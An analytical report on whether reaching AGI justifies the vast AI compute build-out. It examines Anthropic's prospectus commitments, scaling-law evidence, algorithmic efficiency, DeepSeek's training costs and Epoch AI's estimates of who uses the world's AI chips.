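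Anthropic states in its prospectus that its ability to develop and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", Forlini reports. It gives no specific amount or deadline, and it says the compute is needed for frontier models, which is not the same as needing it to reach AGI. Anthropic adds that it competes for compute with some of the world's largest and richest technology companies, so its argument is mostly about keeping up with rivals.

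Anthropic's business plan includes AGI, or something like it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. In this reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Mowshowitz observes that the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Amodei was less restrained in the video for investors, where he spoke of "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

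Investors who buy Anthropic's shares get little say in how much it spends on computing. A single share, held by a company its founders run, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust generally chooses the majority of the board.

#### Why nobody agreed on the total

Fortune published three different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments within two days of the filing, in articles by Forlini, Kahn (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026) and Tully (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* had already carried a figure that Reuters found in a confidential draft. Anthropic amended the prospectus in November, and three later articles cover the amended versions: *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean,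 2026), *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) and *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade, from the confidential draft | KSL |
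| $542 billion to $567 billion | Compute deals of $417 billion, plus capacity for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| About $800 billion | Commitments to all partners, including about $161 billion of leases through Broadcom | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind, from the amended prospectus | Cape Fear Advisors |
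| $900.9 billion | Committed infrastructure spending, from the latest prospectus | EconoTimes |

Most of the differences come from what each writer included. Kahn's $475 billion covers cloud computing, in which the supplier owns the chips. If we add the $161 billion of Broadcom leases and the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity from 2028, the total is $761 billion to $786 billion, close to the $800 billion that both Parekh and Mowshowitz report.

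The totals also mix firm debts with money that Anthropic may never have to pay. Kahn's figure includes as much as $120.5 billion for SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business and rents out computing power. But either company can end those agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft is much firmer, because Anthropic owes it regardless of use and can generally leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus was conditional or open to cancellation.

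Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, a more useful figure for the near future than the headline total of $900 billion. The company's cash at the end of June and the proceeds of the share sale would together cover about three years at that rate, without counting revenue, although the payments will grow. The $900 billion is for capacity that Anthropic has arranged to buy over many years, and it doesn't show how much of that capacity is for training or how much any particular model needs.

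#### The risks in the prospectus

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, but Anthropic can't leave its own commitments so easily. It tells investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them, and also that it expects its revenue growth to slow. Van Lente argues that a promise becomes a requirement because other people come to count on it. For Anthropic the requirement is also legal, because it has signed contracts that it can pay for only by growing rapidly.

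Anthropic's suppliers are a risk too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it in AI, so they could keep scarce chips for themselves, and they could learn about its plans from the capacity it orders. Smaller suppliers may not be able to raise the money to build, and Anthropic warns that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if they can't borrow. Lambda, a cloud company, must secure a lease on a facility, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it will lapse.

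This makes the financing circular in a more worrying way than Amazon's investment does. Lenders finance a data centre because Anthropic has promised to rent it, and Anthropic can keep its promises to its own customers only if the lenders go ahead. On 25 October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centres. His company competes with those firms, so his word alone doesn't establish that this happened, but the warning in the prospectus is about this kind of credit squeeze.

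*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings help to sell AI by presenting it as immensely powerful. They may, but a company that believed its technology could be this dangerous would also have to disclose the risk, so the warning alone doesn't show why Anthropic included it.

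#### SpaceX, on the other side of the contract

SpaceX went public in June 2026, a few months before Anthropic, and bears the opposite risk. Its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show that one unnamed customer paid it about $5.03 billion, or 34.5 percent of its revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. In the same quarter, Anthropic received $5 billion of short-term compute from a supplier it didn't name. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match between the two amounts but relies on Bloomberg for the identification.

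The right to leave with 90 days' notice protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it means SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue within a few months and still have the chips and buildings. The two companies' investors have also paid for different things. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, whereas SpaceX's capital spending is "mushrooming", in Tully's word. Working out who will lose money if AGI is late therefore requires looking at the suppliers' accounts as well as the developers'.

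### Are investors paying for AGI or for revenue?

The AI Now Institute gives the fullest version of the critics' answer. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other use of the money. Stopping seems pointless because people assume that another company will build AGI if this one doesn't. Investment therefore continues, which also protects the few companies that already control data, chips and access to customers.

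The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" itself is a marketing term, and that people who predict paradise and people who predict extinction promote the same inflated idea of what the technology can do.

These critics show who gains from belief in AGI, but they say much less about whether investors acted on that belief. AI Now's evidence consists largely of public statements by executives and officials, which don't show why investors put money in. Barkett's case has the same gap.

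The investor David Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, in the second half of 2025, that only AGI could justify the investments then under discussion for the next decade. Companies were talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of capacity. Cahn applied the argument to Oracle, Meta, the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI laboratories, but not to Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be investing to sell the AI that already existed.

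Cahn suggests imagining the probability of AGI that the market's spending implies and comparing it with the probability that scientists would give. A little algebra makes the idea precise. Suppose a project costs C, returns R if AGI never arrives and returns V if it does. An investor who gives AGI a probability p, and who cares only about the average return, should go ahead if

pV + (1 − p)R ≥ C, which means p ≥ (C − R) / (V − R).

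Suppose the project costs $100 billion and would return $60 billion from ordinary customers. If AGI would make it worth $500 billion, an investor has to think AGI is at least 9 percent likely in order to expect to break even. If AGI would make it worth $5 trillion, less than 1 percent is enough. A vague goal can help raise money partly because there is no agreed limit on what AGI would be worth, so even a sceptic can justify the investment by imagining a larger prize. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a rival company wins instead, which an investor in any one of several competing companies has to allow for.

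The rival explanation also fits the formula. As R rises towards C, the probability of AGI that the investor needs falls to zero, and once R exceeds C, the project pays for itself without AGI. When Cahn was writing, Anthropic's annualised revenue was just over $5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was about $17 billion. Cahn also thought that progress in new models was tapering off, but the models of 2026 showed that it was not. So Cahn's conclusion may have been reasonable in 2025 but may not explain well why people invested in 2026.

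Anthropic's contracts fit the revenue explanation fairly well. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company scrambled to sign them because of unexpected demand for its coding and office products. Competition is another motive, since a cloud company that expects AI to be profitable may overbuild to keep a rival from taking its customers, even if it has no view about AGI.

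The terms of the supplier deals support the same conclusion. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Amazon's $15 billion depends on computing capacity. Neither company made its money conditional on progress towards AGI, although companies can write AGI into a contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in their old agreement.

However, revenue can't explain investment in a company that has none. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had no product on sale when the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that it was worth $30 billion. This is strong evidence that expectations alone can raise money, but that valuation is only about 3 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026.

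Anthropic's share price is harder to interpret. Revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and Parekh reported that some investors had begun to talk of a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion. They seem to have been responding to the slower revenue growth. But the offering still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the shares opened 34 percent higher on their first day. Buyers at those prices are counting on a lot of growth, which they could expect from AGI or from more sales of Anthropic's current products.

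News relevant to only one of the two explanations would help to distinguish them. Share prices should move after an announcement about AGI without sales figures, such as Brockman's remark in September about the "AGI era", if investors are paying for AGI, and after a disappointing sales report without technical news if they are paying for revenue. Researchers would have to compare many such days and allow for what investors already expected before drawing a conclusion. Until November 2026 they could study only suppliers and other listed companies this way, but they can now study Anthropic's own shares.

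Loan documents and investment committee minutes would be more direct evidence, if a lawsuit or an inquiry made them public. They would show what return lenders and shareholders had assumed without AGI. If most had assumed enough revenue to cover the cost even without AGI, talk of it did little to raise the money, however often executives mentioned it.

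## Do more capable models require ever more computing power?

Training a large model costs so much that a developer can usually afford to do it only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training text beforehand. To make that choice, engineers train many smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The scaling laws behind the builders' case come from this work.

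### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β comes from its limited training. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and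 β = 0.28.

The compute for a training run, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter accounts for roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects the model.

For a fixed C, a developer gets the lowest loss by increasing N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both parts of the reducible loss then shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where

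γ = αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving it takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90).

The total loss changes much less, because E is constant. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.87.

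Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found a mistake in the fit. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, refitted the formula and got exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed. With the corrected exponents, extra compute achieves more:

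| | Published exponents | Corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30 percent | 34 percent |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | About 90 times | About 49 times |
| Compute needed to cut it to a quarter | About 8,300 times | About 2,400 times |

Under either set of exponents, each further improvement requires far more compute than the last. But a small change in a fitted exponent changes the compute needed for a large improvement severalfold, which is a reason to distrust any precise long-range forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

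Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice, to increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion, has held up better than their exponents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reproduced and robust. The advice was also a way to save compute. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as much text, using the same compute. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The best-known evidence for scaling therefore also showed that developers had been using compute inefficiently.

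### Why lower loss is not the same as AGI

Nobody knows which value of L, if any, would correspond to AGI. A developer can use the formula to predict how much computing power a given loss will require, but not how many chips or gigawatts AGI would require.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses elementary arithmetic to show that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Loss is an average over an enormous number of guesses, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Arithmetic makes up only a small share of all text, but a model has to learn its rules to predict it well.

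Small improvements can also add up over a long task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple model in which a task has n steps, each with an independent error rate ε. If the system must finish the whole task with probability q, the longest task it can manage has about

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

steps. A system that gets 1 percent of steps wrong can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. If its error rate falls to 0.5 percent, it can manage about 138. Fogelson and colleagues assume that errors fall in step with the reducible loss, so this doubling would take about 90 times the compute. A sceptic can call that a terrible return. A builder can reply that an assistant able to work alone for a day is worth far more than twice as much as one that needs help after half a day.

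Another limitation is that the formula describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning and on text written by other models, so what the model learns changes along with the amount of compute. *Meek Models* leaves open whether its conclusions hold under these conditions, and extending the 2022 formula to AGI is uncertain for the same reason.

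### The case for scale

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct test of what drives progress at the frontier. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers used a regression to divide the differences in scores among four causes: compute, methods shared across the field, methods particular to one company (the "secret sauce") and factors specific to the individual model.

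Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The best model in the earliest part of the sample, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent after an adjustment for guessing, and the best in the latest part, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them. Over the same period, shared improvements in method raised performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. On average, a model that scored 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

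Board games show a similar pattern. Studies reviewed by Fogelson and colleagues found that a program's rating in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four rises steadily each time its training compute multiplies. The history of chess and Go programs looks much the same. Builders can therefore cite a relationship that has held across games and language, and over a 5,000-fold range in language models alone. If it continues, a developer who stops adding compute will fall behind.

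This is strong evidence that compute helps, but some of the compute figures are uncertain. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, as they did for several other closed models. GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression would predict from that estimate, which could mean that the model was inefficient or that the estimate was too high. If the estimate was too high, the analysis overstates the effect of compute. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier.

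They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had good data on the compute used for that reasoning. When they added ten such models, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute. Reasoning models have dominated the frontier since the data ended, so the figure of 80 to 90 percent describes a period that was already coming to an end.

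A regression of this kind shows how leading developers reached the frontier, but not whether they could have reached it with less compute. Companies with the most chips had little reason to look for a way to do so. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay in the lead without superior access to compute. Their data support that conclusion about competition better than any claim about the minimum needed for AGI.

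### How fast do methods improve?

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models. They compared hundreds of models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. If the trend continued, a training run that needs 5 gigawatts today would need about 0.6 gigawatts in two years.

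Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this saving came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the replacements together accounted for less than a factor of ten, and even with generous allowances for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, the total stayed below a factor of 100. More than 99 percent of the 22,000-fold saving therefore did not appear in small models.

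Much of it appeared when they varied the size of the models. The biggest change of the period was the move from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time. Transformers handle many tokens in parallel and underlie nearly all current language models. At a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

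Let f(C) be the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method that uses C. If f is constant, a student with one GPU gets the same proportional saving as Google. Suppose instead that the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one. If q is larger than p, f grows in proportion to C^(1−p/q), so whoever already used the most compute gets the largest proportional saving.

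Gundlach and colleagues can account for a saving of about 3,360-fold by 2023. In logarithmic terms, 88 percent of it comes from two changes that matter more at large scale: the move to transformers and the better balance between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. This estimate is a bold extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budgets were more than a million times the smallest compute in their fitted data. They also studied no method newer than 2023. Still, the experiments are good evidence that small developers have gained much less from algorithmic progress than the headline figure suggests.

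The same work shows that the usual measure of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers train transformers of one fixed design with ever more compute, their methods seem to improve by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. This happens because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Researchers who assume that the compute needed for AGI will halve every eight months may therefore be mistaking some of the effect of added compute for gains in efficiency.

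This gives the builders a good argument. If the most valuable methods look unimpressive in small experiments, a laboratory may need large clusters to discover them as well as to use them. But that doesn't mean each new cluster has to be larger than the last. Many more organisations can afford a 2023 computing budget now than could then, and any of them can use a method that works at that scale.

#### Smaller models that cost more to train

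*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures efficiency by "capability density", the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by that model's actual number. Researchers at Tsinghua University fitted a trend to 29 open base models and found that density doubles about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier with more than 90 percent fewer parameters.

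Developers have found ways to fit more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but apparently not more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. If the density trend applied to factual knowledge, the scores of models of a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The gain was indistinguishable from zero.

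A denser model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, either. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That ratio of tokens to parameters is almost a hundred times the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. By the 6ND rule, training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than Chinchilla took, even though Chinchilla has almost nine times as many parameters. Meta had a good reason to do this, since a smaller model takes less compute each time somebody uses it. The densing law is therefore mainly evidence about the compute needed to run models, and it can't show that training runs are getting smaller.

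### Reaching a level first and reaching it later

Efficiency gains are much larger below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a score that a model had already reached by January 2023. Among the major developers, the compute required fell by a factor of about 50 during the period they studied. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

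Some of that saving depends on computation already used to train a larger model. The 50-fold fall ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10^21.4 operations. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, then training the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The 6ND rule gives about 10^21.4 operations for this retraining alone, so the figure appears to leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

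Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and it is one of several reasons why followers pay less. They also know that the goal is achievable, can read about methods that worked, and don't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. So a cheap copy of last year's best model is good evidence that many people will soon have models that capable, but weak evidence that anyone could have built the first one for the same price.

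*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* makes the stronger claim that followers will eventually come close to the leaders themselves. It models one developer that always spends $1,000 on training and another that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and their methods become 2.8 times as efficient. The bigger spender pulls ahead at first, but each further cut in loss costs it more, while the smaller one can still make cheaper improvements. With these numbers, the gap in loss is widest a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, then shrinks.

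The assumption that both developers benefit equally from new methods is doubtful, because the later experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that developers with small budgets gain much less. Fogelson and colleagues, who include the three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, reply that this would slow the convergence but not prevent it, as long as the small developer keeps improving at some exponential rate.

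The argument also depends on how ability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between systems with more and less computing power eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, but can last or grow on measures without one. For example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so expensive computers no longer offer an advantage for beating people at chess. In a match between two chess programs, however, the one with more computing power may still win.

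AGI is a threshold, like beating the world chess champion. If the trends in chips and methods continue, the cost of reaching it should fall until a fixed budget is enough. That makes it hard to defend the claim that AGI will always need infrastructure on today's scale. This reasoning doesn't apply to superintelligence, which has no obvious ceiling, or to a race to be first. The theory also doesn't predict when a fixed budget will be enough, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that the leaders may pull further ahead before the gap closes.

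Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker criticize the preference for size more broadly in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024). They argue that compute demands are growing faster than performance, and that the fixation on scale draws attention away from useful applications in areas such as health and education and concentrates power in the few companies able to pay. On many practical tasks, performance does level off as models grow, and a small model that reaches that level is the better choice. But their argument is about which AI is worth building, and someone could accept all of it and still think that the first AGI will take an enormous cluster.

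### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open model that competed with leading American ones, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. A month later, after DeepSeek had released a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. Many commentators took the reported training cost as proof that the American build-out was unnecessary.

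In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours used in training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The training ran on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. About 2.664 million of the hours went on the main training run, 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final stage that turns it into a usable assistant.

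According to the same report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of running the model for users and the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $100 million to buy at an illustrative installed price of $50,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

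So $5.6 million is a plausible price for renting the chips for one successful run, and DeepSeek never presented it as anything more. Comparing it with American companies' entire budgets was a mistake. A fairer comparison is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released five months earlier. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it, about eleven times as many as V3 took, on chips that were at least as good. DeepSeek reported higher scores than Llama's on most tests. The saving was large, but far smaller than the thousandfold difference some headlines implied.

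Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded at the time that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. Amodei had an interest in playing down the achievement, because he was arguing for tighter export controls on the chips a competitor used, but his account fits the pattern in other data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, which is useful but not exceptional among the large companies they studied.

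### How far behind are Chinese and other open models?

Open models are those whose parameters anyone can download, and many of the strongest come from China. In July 2026 Fogelson and colleagues wrote that developers of such models had reproduced the abilities of expensive closed ones after a short delay, "often less than a year". They cite measurements from 2024 and 2025. A benchmark of research skill published in October 2026 provides more recent but less direct evidence. Its designers tested three Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, and didn't count any of them as a frontier model when that model came out.

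The compute needed to match the leaders after that delay is much harder to establish, because many developers no longer publish the size of their largest models or of their training data. A rough estimate can assume that leading developers multiply their training compute by 4.1 a year, the historical rate for notable models, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year. A company one year behind would then need about 9 percent of the leaders' current training compute, or 24 percent if methods didn't improve at all.

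On these assumptions, a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of an American rival's compute could stay about a year behind indefinitely, but only if it increased its compute at the same rate. This is consistent with the builders' view that everyone has to keep spending. But the lead may be worth little, because if AGI is a threshold, a country that trails by a year reaches it a year later with a small fraction of the leader's infrastructure.

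### Does AI-run research need less compute?

Developers use much of their research compute for experiments, and researchers who choose experiments well need to run fewer. If AI systems become better than people at choosing experiments, they could reduce the hardware needed for further progress. Some forecasters expect a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own methods so quickly that its abilities grow rapidly even with a fixed stock of chips.

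*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or improving a small language model. The system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, always the same one, wrote the code and ran it on a single GPU for up to 40 hours per attempt. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, tackled the same problems under the same conditions. The AI systems were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

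Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this standard, meaning that it typically needed less than half the GPU time to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between problems. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

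The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn looked only at a model's best score, ignoring how quickly the model reached it, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a truly new component, but none of the human experts' solutions had one either.

The tests were easier than real research in some ways. Each problem came with a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half. Frontier laboratories also run many experiments at once on thousands of chips, whereas TasteVal allowed one experiment at a time on a single GPU. If the best methods can be identified only at large scale, as the work on transformers suggests, skill on one GPU may not carry over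 to frontier research.

Even a saving that did carry over might not reduce total computing use. TasteVal's 40-hour limit covers the experiments but not the computation needed to run the AI model that acts as the researcher. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours of GPU time comes to $100, so most of the money probably went on running the AI models. Some of the computation saved on experiments is therefore used for inference instead. A laboratory that gets twice as much from each GPU also has a stronger reason to buy more of them, particularly if its rivals have the same tools.

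TasteVal still casts serious doubt on the assumption that today's compute requirement is fixed. A doubling every three months would be a 16-fold gain in a year, faster than any company can build data centres. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway progress from better research choices alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on less than a year of data. But if it's even partly right, software could change how much compute AGI needs before many of the planned data centres are finished.

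### Is scale enough?

In the 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76 percent doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Results since then have made that doubt look misplaced. *Condensing Law of Security Information* notes that by late 2026 language models were finding security flaws in software and solving open problems in mathematics. By then, Opus 5.5 was also designing experiments more efficiently than the best of the experts recruited to compete with it.

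It is hard to say whether these results prove the respondents wrong, because "current approaches" is as vague as "AGI". A respondent who meant larger models trained only to predict text can say that reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning supplied what those models lacked. A builder can answer that reasoning models were already on sale when the survey appeared, and that companies have been scaling them up ever since.

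Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no single model will be enough, however large, because it has to compromise between tasks that pull its parameters in different directions, whereas a system of specialised agents can give each task to the right one. In their mathematical analysis, the agent system's error shrinks far faster as training data grows. They get this result partly by assuming that tasks divide cleanly, that the system nearly always picks the right agent, and that the single model can't discover the divisions for itself. Large models seem to learn many such divisions without help, so the advantage is probably much smaller in practice. Even if Liao and colleagues are right, dozens of agents working on one problem may need less compute for training than a single giant model but much more for inference.

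## What is the computing power used for, and is there demand for it?

At the end of 2025, most of the world's AI chips were not doing research for the few companies trying to build AGI. They would have been if companies were building data centres mainly to reach AGI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power and spending in AI, puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at about 10 to 15 percent for all its work, including answering ChatGPT's users.

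### Who uses the world's AI chips

The estimate starts from OpenAI's published figures for the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which required assuming which chips OpenAI was renting. A second calculation, based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, gave a broadly similar number.

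The world total is less certain. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet installed or powered. If chips take three months to come online, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11 percent of them; if they take six, the figures are about 12 million and 14 percent. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. They also exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's total.

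Anthropic and Musk's xAI had less than OpenAI, and the three together had roughly 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta owned about a third between them, but much of it wasn't used for frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's models for business customers. Meta needs many chips to choose the posts and ads people see on Instagram. The five best-equipped developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI doesn't break down the remainder, but says it probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models, and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics.

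The leaders' share has probably risen since then. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. In its newsletter, Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

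For now, though, a developer that wants more compute for a large AGI project can outbid other users for existing chips rather than wait for the world's total to grow. At the end of 2025, the chips in operation worldwide amounted to seven to nine times what OpenAI was using, although they were spread over too many sites and owners for anyone to combine them in one training run.

### Research, training runs and customers

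Epoch AI also compared what MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less reliable because they come from press reports, and Epoch AI worked out the cost of inference from a reported profit margin.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference | Research share of compute |
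|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 percent |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79 percent |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95 percent |

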